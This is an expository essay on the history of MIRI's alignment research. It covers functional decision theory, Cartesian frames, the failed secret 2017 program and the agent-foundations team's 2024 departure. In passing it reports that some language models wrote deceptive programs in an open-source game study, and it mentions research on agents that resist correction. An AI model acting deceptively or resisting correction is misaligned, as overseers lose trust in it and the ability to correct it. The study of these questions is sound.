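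In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a more extreme case. A person must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she predicted that the person would take the right-hand one. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. The person can see the bomb, and a note says that the predictor expected the person to take the right-hand box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the person will die. MacAskill wrote the piece quickly to help explain the disagreement between academic decision theorists and the community around MIRI, and said he was not much of a decision theorist.

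Defenders reply that someone who would go left even on seeing the bomb will almost never see one. If a vast number of people face this predictor, nearly all of those who would go left save $100, and defenders say the critics consider only the one in a trillion trillion who dies. The critics answer that decision theory is about which choice is rational in the situation one is in. They agree that it can be beneficial to be the kind of person who refuses blackmail, or to program a machine to refuse it, but consider this a separate question.

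If the critics are right about how to divide the questions, functional decision theory may be wrong as a theory of rational choice and still be useful to MIRI, because people who build an AI system have to decide how it will behave in every situation it might meet. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), Noah Topper of the University of Central Florida simulated direct competition between agents following the three theories, and he reports that functional decision theory did well. This result also bears mainly on design. Such a simulation can show which agents collect the most resources in a given environment, and critics who separate useful dispositions from rational acts can accept that.

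Another objection affects both uses of the theory. To apply it, one has to know which other systems are computing the same function, and what would have happened if the function had given a different output. If two calculators do the same arithmetic but one displays negative numbers without the minus sign, it is unclear whether they compute the same function. A mathematical function also cannot have a different output from the one it has, so imagining one means imagining a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for reasoning about what would follow from a different output. A later essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that the theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that the ones it supposedly gives are very implausible. A reader replied on LessWrong that many of the best philosophers now do some of their work in industry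 and that a significant share of them accept some version of the theory, but gave no figures.

Soares had worried that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, and in this case they did. Yudkowsky and Soares thought they had cleared up a confusion about what a prediction depends on, but several philosophers who read the work carefully thought the two had answered a different question or left the main one open. FairBot and logical induction have not met the same kind of resistance, probably because their main claims are theorems that outsiders can check.

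### Ways of dividing up the world

Standard models of agency separate the agent from its environment and connect the two through a fixed channel. Demski and Garrabrant had argued that real agents have no such built-in boundary. *Cartesian frames*, which Scott Garrabrant introduced on the Alignment Forum in 2020, let researchers draw the boundary in different places and compare the results.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of acts *A*, a set of states of the environment *E*, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair of an act and a state. For example, a driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and the weather can be rainy, cloudy or sunny. Each outcome has a number that represents how much she likes it.

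| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she discovers a country road that is always fast and has a good view, her new frame has an extra row with a 6 in every column. A *morphism* matches one frame to another by sending each act in the first to an act in the second, and each environment state in the second back to one in the first, so that the outcomes agree. In this example, a morphism can match each old road and each kind of weather with itself.

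Garrabrant and colleagues use morphisms to define when one agent is part of another. A company can be the agent in one frame, while in others the agent is its sales department or a personal assistant and everything else is the environment. This also covers commitments. If the driver promises not to use the country road, the driver with two options is a *subagent* of the driver who had three. The definition gives "part" a precise meaning, which makes it relevant to one of the questions in *Embedded Agency*, how an agent can keep its parts from working against each other.

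The mathematics behind Cartesian frames was decades old. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the frames are exactly Chu spaces, which Po-Hsiang Chu described in an appendix to a monograph by the mathematician Michael Barr. *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2009) lists proposed uses of Chu spaces in hardware verification, game theory and other fields. MIRI's contribution was to interpret them as a theory of agents and their parts.

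*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) is about how to tell which of two things came first. The usual method, due largely to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents causes as arrows between variables and infers their direction from statistical patterns. It starts from a given list of variables. If the list contains only two, and they are correlated, the data fit an arrow in either direction.

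Garrabrant's method also uses variables that can be defined from those on the list. Suppose a machine sends a 1 in 30 percent of cases and a 0 in the rest, and noise flips one signal in ten. Define a third variable as whether the sent and received signals differ. It is independent of the signal sent, since the noise affects 0s and 1s equally, but not of the signal received, because about 21 percent of the 1s that arrive are errors, compared with about 5 percent of the 0s. The simplest explanation is that the received signal depends on two independent things, the signal sent and the noise, so the sent signal came first. In Garrabrant's terms, the set of possible outcomes breaks up into independent *factors*, and one variable comes before another if the factors that determine it are some, but not all, of the factors that determine the other. Like Pearl's method, this assumes that the independence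 in the data is not a coincidence.

### The other main results

The team also published on several related questions, sometimes with research associates and other collaborators. Its best-known other results, along with some by MIRI researchers working on neighboring problems, include these:

| Date | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Definability of truth in probabilistic logic | How can a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without running into paradoxes? |
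| 2015 | Corrigibility | How can one design an agent that does not resist correction? |
| 2015 | Reflective oracles | How can ideal agents reason about a world that contains other agents like themselves? |
| 2018, expanded in 2020 | *Embedded Agency* | How can an agent reason about a world that it is part of? |
| 2019 | Risks from learned optimization | When does training produce a system that pursues goals of its own? |
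| 2020 | Infra-Bayesianism | How can an agent learn if none of its hypotheses is true? |

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents too small to hold a full description of their world, a problem Demski and Garrabrant had described. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial; for instance, it might describe the weather on even days and leave odd days open. The agent then prepares for the worst case its hypothesis allows. Economists and statisticians had long studied decisions with incomplete probabilities, and Kosoy and Appel extended the idea to agents that learn over time. MIRI (2020) named infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of the year, but warned that its public work was not representative of all its research.

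MIRI also recruited team members through the open forums where much of this work appeared. In its November 2018 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) advised people who wanted agent-foundations jobs to discuss alignment problems on LessWrong, on the Alignment Forum or in local groups, because it generally hired people it had met in these ways or through visits and summer programs. That month, it also announced its policy of keeping most results private.

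### What Open Philanthropy thought

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had its technical advisers and outside academics review the agent-foundations research in 2016. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy could support. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly to compensate it for taking part in the review.

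In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. Its advisers were still skeptical on balance, but a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher made Open Philanthropy more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The published paper helped bring in a much larger grant because someone outside MIRI could read it and vouch for it. By 2020, according to MIRI, Open Philanthropy was giving it $4.38 million a year, more than half of MIRI's spending.

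Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that MIRI's size seemed about right, partly because agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers, so funding it would do little to attract new people to the field. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on agent foundations, thinks this was a serious mistake. He points out that Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI at about the same time and almost $10 million to university groups, and argues that it was relying on the taste of researchers who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Ngo concedes he has a professional interest in the question, but says he was dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety.

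Dewey's argument is reasonable if the aim is to recruit AI researchers, but it is weak evidence about whether the research was good. The review of logical induction is better evidence, though it was one person's opinion of the team's strongest paper.

### Later work by other people

Researchers who have never worked at MIRI continue to use some of these results, especially those on programs that read each other's code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how different cooperative programs fare against each other. It cites Barasz and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell on surprises and problems in this branch of game theory. Critch, who had worked on logical induction at MIRI, also published a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

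Language models have since made the setting less artificial, because they can read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models could predict and classify the strategies in programs. They also had models submit programs to play against each other, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs cooperated, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

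*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents agents' strategies as ordinary code so that other agents can read them. An agent that could see its opponent's strategy could choose the best response, but a neural network's strategy consists of millions of numbers that another agent cannot interpret. With strategies written as code, a language model reads the opponent's program, writes a response, and revises it using the game scores and tests of whether the code runs. This worked in several simple coordination games and in one where agents on a grid must cooperate to collect food.

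While preparing their paper, Lin and colleagues found that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had reached its central idea first, that language models could make program equilibrium practical. They acknowledged this and decided not to submit that version to a conference. This is a small, recent example of independent discovery. The idea seems to have become fairly easy to find once capable language models were available.

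It is less clear how much MIRI influenced either project. Lin and colleagues present FairBot as a standard example and explain how Löb's theorem lets two copies cooperate. But their method relies on a language model's approximate understanding of the code instead of searching for proofs, which they consider impractical for arbitrary programs. It therefore gives up FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. The concept of program equilibrium comes from Tennenholtz, and both projects might well have happened without MIRI.

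The team's other ideas have also attracted outside collaborators. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) extended the work on factored sets so that it can describe causes at different levels of detail, such as particles and the objects they make up. Four of the six authors gave MIRI as an affiliation, and another was at the University of Amsterdam. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the 2025 work on several agents learning together, also builds on the idea of an agent that is part of its world.

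### Does it matter for present AI systems?

Slepnev, who proved the FairBot result, has written that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are developing now. He called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and said he disliked seeing people oversell it.

Ngo thinks much more highly of it. He counts the FairBot result and the work on decision theory among the deep insights of the early alignment community, and reports that a professor of logic told him the 2013 paper on the definability of truth belongs in every logic textbook. He admits that nobody has yet built on the decision theory or the FairBot result in ways that make their depth obvious. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the team a clear success at the time and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in the wider AI world.

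One reader objected to Ngo that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory as clean as those in physics, so any such theory would need absurdly simplified assumptions. Another participant replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or living things before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands always looks messy. That is a good reason to keep trying, but it cannot show that intelligence has a simple theory.

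The later work fits Slepnev's view better than the employee's. Other researchers have used the team's results in game theory, the study of causes and theories of learning agents, which is a respectable record for so few people. But none of these uses has given developers a method for aligning the systems they build. MIRI said in 2018 that its results were meant to give future developers a clear view of the problem, not to provide such a method directly. The four results have met that aim unevenly. FairBot and logical induction replaced vague questions with precise ones that other people accept. Cartesian frames and factored sets offer new vocabulary that few people have adopted so far, and philosophers still dispute whether functional decision theory made anything clearer.

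## The unpublished program and the end of the team

From 2018 to 2020, MIRI's largest effort was the program it had begun in 2017, not agent foundations. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders know the program mostly from MIRI's fundraising posts and annual reviews. These were written partly for donors, so there is reason to discount the hopeful ones a little, and the bad news in them is easier to believe.

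### An alternative to gradient descent

MIRI (2017) announced in its year-end fundraiser that it was starting to explore new research directions, which it had hoped to do since 2015 if it could afford a larger team. The fundraiser raised $2.5 million from 358 donors. Benya Fallenstein, who had written the 2014 agenda with Soares, was already working on a predecessor of the program by about 2015. The rest of the program grew out of separate ideas from Yudkowsky and Soares.

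According to Soares's *2018 Update* (2018), the most ambitious aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent. A neural network's behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The training program measures how wrong the network's answers are, moves each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting network often works well, but nobody has decided what any of the numbers mean, so it is hard to tell what the network is aiming at. Soares compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control.

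MIRI wanted a method that applied as broadly as gradient descent but that people could understand from the start. Soares said the method would not have to compete on efficiency, speed of development or ease of use, which makes it unclear why companies racing each other would have adopted it. But his immediate goal was to understand optimization better, and he called the work "blue sky" research that most outsiders would think had no practical interest.

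The program had two other themes. One was to find parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The other was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously tried in software. Soares told potential recruits they might help answer questions such as whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer.

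The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language in which every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". The compiler rejects a program whose types do not fit together. Type theory, the mathematics behind this, allows much stricter types. In some languages a programmer can make "list in alphabetical order" a type, and then a sorting program that compiles is a proof that it sorts correctly. This suited people who wanted to reason exactly about the systems they built. In late 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, to work on languages that run fast and support this kind of proof. He also helped with the new research program.

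### The tiling paper

Soares's claimed solution to the original tiling problem was the most specific result MIRI reported from this period. A design for an agent *tiles* if agents of that design would approve of building more agents like themselves. The problem is hard because of Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent must prove, for every action, "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe". But by Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this about an action can also prove that the action is safe, so it would approve every action, including disastrous ones. An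 agent whose axioms prove only true statements can avoid this problem by trusting only successors with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

MIRI seems to have thought highly of the solution. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reported significant progress on tiling and rated the year's work in that area 4, on a scale where 3 meant modest progress. MIRI had predicted a 1. In its fundraiser that November, MIRI (2018) described its other recent agent foundations results as relatively small compared with Soares's forthcoming paper. In May 2019 MIRI still called the paper forthcoming.

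The paper does not seem to have been published. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject, includes explanations by Soares from 2013 and 2015 and posts by others up to 2024, but apparently nothing that sets out his solution. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski planned to build on a "limited" result by a colleague, Sam Eisenstat, for agents that reason by logical induction. Those agents are uncertain about mathematics, so a solution to the original problem might not have helped Demski much. Soares may have found a flaw in his proof, or he may never have written it up, since he had said he was no longer putting much time into papers.

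### How large the program became

MIRI expanded quickly to carry out the new research. In December 2017, it reported the first hires for an engineering team and planned to add ten researchers to its staff of about eleven within two years (MIRI, 2017). Two years later, it had added eight and expected a ninth in February 2020, for a total of twenty, including one on a six-month trial (MIRI, 2019).

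| Year | Spending | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | About 11 at the end of the year |
| 2018 | Just over $3.75 million | Three added by the following May |
| 2019 | About $6 million | 19 by December |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | 20 expected in February; some left late in the year |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Fewer, after MIRI scaled back |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Agent-foundations team left in June |

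In December 2020, MIRI expected to spend slightly above $7.4 million that year, some of it on relocating staff during the COVID-19 pandemic.

MIRI's twenty researchers were about as many as a small team can have, and they were not all working on the same program. MIRI also intended to hire about ten more by the end of 2021, which would have exceeded that limit. So it was testing a closed program more than a deliberately small one. MIRI spent much of the new money on finding people. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and hosted nine research interns for about two and a half months each. It also spent about $300,000 more than planned on a new office, partly to rebuild an open layout that did not suit its researchers.

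Cryptocurrency paid for part of the early growth and made up 42 percent of contributions in 2017, when prices peaked. In 2018 MIRI raised just over $5.1 million. Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million, an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave $1.02 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, recommended $529,000. By December 2020, more than two-thirds of MIRI's income that year had come from Open Philanthropy, with another $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors. MIRI could still raise money while keeping its research secret, but it had come to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy's opinion of work that the public could not see.

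### From 2018 to "largely failed"

In November 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough basic confusion in time to help the people who would build smarter-than-human AI. He wrote that none of the researchers expected the new work to die out soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic problem in getting such a system to perform limited tasks safely. He also believed it was easier to see where to go next in the new program than it had been in agent foundations, so MIRI felt able to hire people whose research tastes were less like its own.

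The following May, MIRI described its progress as steady and significant but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. By December 2019, Soares reported feeling less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at an obstacle for hours and then realize that they had been thinking about it wrongly. They might notice, for example, that order theory, the mathematics of how things are ordered or ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. However, he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clarifying his own ideas, and he had expected exciting results sooner. He still thought they would come "reasonably soon".

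A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

MIRI gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly. Soares argued that alignment research has a deadline, so researchers should abandon a project that is slow enough, even if it would eventually succeed. If smarter-than-human AI arrives in twenty years, a project with a 5 percent chance of succeeding in ten years is more useful than one that would almost certainly succeed in thirty. The same urgency had been a reason for keeping the work secret in 2018. Even so, many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory.

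The two December reports also bear on whether a team can judge its own deconfusion. In 2019 Soares's main evidence of progress was that he and his colleagues felt less confused. That feeling led him to expect results that did not arrive. It may still have been accurate, since someone can understand a subject slightly better each week and still be decades from a useful result.

MIRI partly credited its new surroundings for the change of course. In March 2020 much of its staff moved to more rural areas because of the pandemic, and many researchers spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups. They reported surprisingly large benefits, saying that they got feedback faster, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most to their plans, and changed direction more often, most notably by leaving the 2017 program. These reports lend some support to Soares's view that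 seclusion helps people concentrate, though the researchers were again judging their own productivity. They were also with their colleagues all day, which may have helped more than being far from everyone else.

Some staff left, some tried to rescue the program, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI still supported the program on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. Its researchers followed whatever directions they thought best, since its leaders saw no direction that deserved a large commitment. The leaders were just as pessimistic about most alignment proposals from outside MIRI, and did not expect their next project to resemble the popular ones. A MIRI employee later said, as a personal opinion, that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

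### The agent-foundations team after 2020

Soares's verdict applied to the program begun in 2017, not to agent foundations. The agent-foundations team had its own questions and its own leader, Scott Garrabrant, and it introduced Cartesian frames the same year the other program failed. MIRI also hired for the team much more slowly. Secrecy still affected the team, because the 2018 policy covered most of MIRI's other research.

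MIRI used to predict how much progress it would make in each area of agent foundations and then grade itself. This gave outsiders one of their few ways to compare its expectations with its results. For 2018, Garrabrant predicted modest progress on decision theory and on how agents can model a world that contains them. Judging by what MIRI had published, he graded the first as weak to modest and the second as limited. Of five categories, three fell short of his predictions and two met them. MIRI explained that more of its research had stayed private than he had expected, so the grades were not a good measure of its overall progress. It then stopped making the predictions because it could not foresee what it would choose to release.

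### The change of strategy and the team's departure

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was likely to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that governments would act. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, the median answer was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away.

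Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further: they thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at all with their present intelligence, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter. One colleague disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that it could use its experience in agent foundations to help develop safety standards. In the announcement, MIRI promised to continue its alignment research and expand the research team.

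Within about six months MIRI had parted with its best-known researchers. MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent-foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced they increasingly doubted that such research would yield significant results in time. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and did not suggest that its ideas were wrong. As in 2020, MIRI's leaders were stopping research mainly because they thought it was too slow.

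They had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning that MIRI would receive and manage donations for it. Under sponsorship, donors could have funded agent foundations without funding MIRI's other work. The newsletter did not explain why parting ways had seemed better.

One reader challenged the decision on LessWrong. MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and the reader pointed out that a halt is useful because it gives people time to do something else. The reader added that if smarter people were going to solve alignment later, they would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on. Someone replying from MIRI's side said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations.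 The person replying also thought it was good that the research existed.

The reader had a point. "Too slow" is a strong reason to drop research if AI development continues at its present pace, but a much weaker one if MIRI succeeds in stopping development. MIRI could answer that it thought a halt unlikely and that the money would do more good spent on making one more likely, but this does not explain why it rejected fiscal sponsorship, which would have let other people fund the research.

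Another reader wrote an open letter against the decision but chose not to publish it after talking to the team. The reader had concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda.

### Demski's account

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications had taken up more since. He had not yet found funding and asked readers to support him directly. People inside and outside MIRI had told him he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

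Demski planned to continue working on tiling, which he now described as a question about trust. Researchers need to know when an AI system would keep its safe properties as it modified itself, and when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He also planned to continue with deconfusion, because he thought confusion about concepts such as human values was still what held AI safety back.

Demski no longer wanted to work in secret. He accepted that some work should be private, chiefly research on dangerous AI capabilities, but highly secretive work at MIRI had left him feeling "somewhat burned-out". He found it hard to see how such work would do any good. People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secrecy slowed research significantly by depriving it of feedback, though he noted that some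 people at MIRI believed the opposite.

Demski worked under the 2018 policy, so his account is the most direct evidence against MIRI's claim that the policy would speed up research. Like the reports from MIRI's closed retreats, it is a personal impression, and he wrote it after losing his job. The retreat reports and his account may also describe different things, since a few days in a closed room can be liberating even if several years of keeping secrets are tiring. His complaint about what would happen to a good result is harder to answer, because Soares had listed some groups MIRI might share findings with but had set no procedure or date for sharing them.

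### Where the researchers went

Several people wanted the team to re-form elsewhere. In 2024, the reader who had withheld the open letter was helping the team's members look for a fiscal sponsor, and thought it would probably work out for most of them. But the members had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, so the most likely short-term arrangement was an organization that would host them as individual researchers. Another participant thought this was better than pushing them toward a common plan, and that any such plan should come from their research.

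In November 2024 Demski was looking for collaborators on tiling. He hoped to build on unpublished research that he and Martin Soto had done the previous summer on decision theory for agents uncertain about mathematics. At least part of the team's research therefore continued after the team ended, but it was done by independent researchers who had to find their own funding.

Others have tried to create new places for this kind of research. AFFINE, a program for people who want to work on the foundations of alignment, grew out of a worry about how the field rewards newcomers. Its organizers argue that funders and colleagues favor easily recognized results, and that most training programs expect something to show within months. Newcomers in an unsettled field can meet these demands only by accepting someone else's framing of the problem. They then work on easier questions, such as how to control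 weak or moderately capable systems, instead of how to align a superintelligence.

This resembles Soares's complaint about having to justify early ideas to a wide audience, but AFFINE addresses the problem by giving people time and a supportive group rather than by having them keep their results private. Mateusz Bagiński created the program. AFFINE has held one seminar and scheduled a second, and its organizers hope to add a longer fellowship and eventually a hub that supports several research organizations. They also want to study MIRI's old workshops for ideas. It is too early to say whether the program will produce good theory.

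### MIRI's work since the team left

By late 2024 MIRI had concluded that technical research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI (2024) said it was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". A year later it described this as a small amount of in-house work.

MIRI's spending had meanwhile recovered to about $7.1 million in 2025, not far below its 2020 peak, but most of the money now went to other things. In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the race to build superintelligence. MIRI's governance team studied how countries could monitor the chips used to train AI. For 2026 MIRI expected a budget of around $8 million and planned to hire more people for communications and policy. The technical questions it most wanted new staff to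 answer were about how to verify an international halt.

MIRI does not appear to have released the technical results of the program it began in 2017. Outsiders know the program's aims, some of its tools and the remark about order theory, but not what the researchers built or which approaches they abandoned. The public work that followed came mostly from agent foundations and related research. Soares had meant to share private results once they were mature. A failed project may never reach that stage, even though a record of what went wrong could save other people years.

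When the agent-foundations team left, readers on LessWrong asked MIRI for a postmortem of its research and of the 2013 decision to concentrate on mathematics. A MIRI employee later told a prospective donor that projects had a chance only if someone with a clear and ambitious vision led them, and that small, clear projects worked out more often than large or vague ones. The employee apologized that these general lessons were probably not much use. Anyone now looking for an alternative to gradient descent would start with little more than the three themes that Soares listed in 2018.

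## Whether the failure can be put down to smallness or secrecy

In 2020 Soares wrote that the program begun in 2017 had largely failed. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. He did not mention secrecy or the size of the team, but either of these, or insularity, could count as carrying out research badly. When MIRI parted with the agent-foundations team in 2024, its leaders gave another reason, that such research was too slow for the time left.

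### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations may be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The problem was too hard | Open groups and larger groups also fail on the same questions |
| Time was too short | The work was still advancing when MIRI stopped it, and people who continue it get further |
| The theory was wrong | Everyone who starts from the theory gets stuck, while people with a different theory do not |
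| The team was too small | Research speeds up as the team hires, or a newcomer supplies a skill that the team lacked |
| The team was closed | Mistakes survive longer than in open teams, and comparable open teams do better |
| The team was insular | The team overlooks or repeats published work and gives outside critics little weight |

It is hard to tell whether MIRI failed because the problem was too difficult or because it had too little time. If the research needed thirty years and MIRI had ten, both explanations are correct.

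A theory of intelligence may also have been premature. One reader of a 2026 essay by Ngo argued that steam engines came more than a century before the science of thermodynamics, and that scientists needed the engines as something to measure. Another replied that Thomas Savery's early engine drew on Denis Papin's research and James Watt's on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, but agreed that the science depended heavily on the engineering and that Papin and Black were experimenters, not theorists working with symbols. If agency is like heat in this respect, a theory team in 2017 had too little to observe, and publishing its work would not have helped much.

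MIRI's hiring is slight evidence against the idea that the program mainly needed more people. MIRI expected its new directions to make good use of engineers from many backgrounds, so that progress would grow with the hours people put in. It then added eight researchers in two years, and Soares still found the work too slow. But new staff take time to become useful, and a program that fails with twenty researchers might succeed with two hundred.

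### How much one failure can show

It is tempting to conclude from the program's failure that secrecy does not work. Bayes' rule shows how weak that inference is.

Suppose an open team has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at something as ambitious as MIRI's program. An observer thinks it equally likely that secrecy makes no difference and that it cuts the chance to 5 percent. A closed team then tries and fails. The probability of that failure was 90 percent if secrecy makes no difference and 95 percent if it is harmful. The observer's probability that secrecy is harmful therefore rises only from 50 percent to about 51 percent, because failure was likely either way.

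Failure is much stronger evidence against people who expected success than against secrecy. Suppose MIRI's supporters had given the program a 50 percent chance of success and its critics had given it 5 percent. Failure would then have a probability of 50 percent if the supporters were right and 95 percent if the critics were. An observer who began evenly divided between them would end up about 66 percent confident in the critics. Twelve closed teams would have to fail independently to move her that far toward believing that secrecy is harmful. A single success would change her view more than a single failure, lowering her confidence that secrecy is harmful from 50 to 33 percent.

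How to judge the failure therefore depends largely on what MIRI expected. Soares called success "very possible" in 2018 but gave no number. The MIRI employee who later called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet also claimed, of the staff's estimates of a project's chance of success, that "we seem to be actually pretty calibrated". If they gave this push a 5 percent chance, its failure doesn't show poor judgment, and it may well have been the right bet, given how valuable success would have been. But MIRI does not appear to have published those estimates, so outsiders can't check the claim. The predictions it published for agent foundations in 2018 were too high in three areas out of five, though MIRI blamed this partly on unpublished results.

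In 2018 the researchers expected that the new work would not die out soon. Outsiders can at least check this prediction, which proved wrong within two years, but it is better evidence of how well the researchers judged the program's prospects than of how secrecy affected the work. Evidence about the effect of secrecy has to come from how the research went, and most accounts of that come from people who were there.

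### Jessica Taylor's account of secrecy inside MIRI

Jessica Taylor worked on logical induction and reflective oracles as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality), she counts these projects among her best research. But in her last year there, she writes, MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. It told her and other researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

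Taylor goes further in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She says MIRI constantly encouraged her to think about the harm that publishing might do, but not about the good it might do or the harm of concealment. She thought MIRI put secrecy ahead of "making research progress at a decent pace". She also says employees and donors couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was secret too.

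The rule Taylor describes is stricter than closure, because her colleagues were also withholding their projects from each other. If a closed team of twelve splits into four equal groups that don't discuss their work with each other, each researcher has two colleagues to learn from and get criticism from instead of eleven, and no outside critics to replace the others. In the 2018 announcement, by contrast, Soares said researchers could share ideas with colleagues immediately. Taylor had left by then, and MIRI may have relaxed the rule.

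Soares replied that he thought Taylor was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them", but he felt she had misunderstood or misconstrued him in some of the conversations she described. His example was about MIRI's plans and didn't address the rule about colleagues. He had described his best current idea for using a limited AI system to get through the most dangerous period, and he says she took it for something MIRI had to do. He remembered regular miscommunications of this kind before she left. In his reply to her second post, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted".

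One of their disagreements shows how secrecy can make misunderstandings worse. By Taylor's account, Soares told her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available, would not say what they were, and encouraged her to work it out herself. She concluded that he was claiming to have dangerous knowledge. Soares answered that he had not meant that the pieces were likely to be available, and had not expected either of them to find a workable design. In an open group, a colleague could have asked what the pieces were, and Taylor and Soares would probably have discovered the misunderstanding within minutes.

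Much of Taylor's writing is about a psychotic episode she had in October 2017, and she thinks MIRI's secrecy contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes for the same community, put more weight on other influences, and she rejected his explanation. Their dispute is about what caused her illness, so it doesn't settle whether MIRI had the rule or whether the rule slowed research.

Readers also argued over the rule. One thought it made no sense for people who all understood the danger to hide their work from each other. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what they need to know, because some leaks are inevitable and this limits the damage. A critic replied that MIRI's rule hid only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would tell a rival almost nothing about how to build AI. MIRI could have let people say they had one without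 saying what it was. This seems right, unless the secret was that MIRI had such projects at all. Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with MIRI's support, accepted that only some employees might know certain secrets but found the rule "very extreme".

Demski, who worked at MIRI later than Taylor, also thought secrecy slowed research. Accounts from two former researchers in different periods are better evidence than one, but they are not a fair sample, because people who leave unhappily have more reason to write about it and those who found secrecy useful may still be keeping their work secret.

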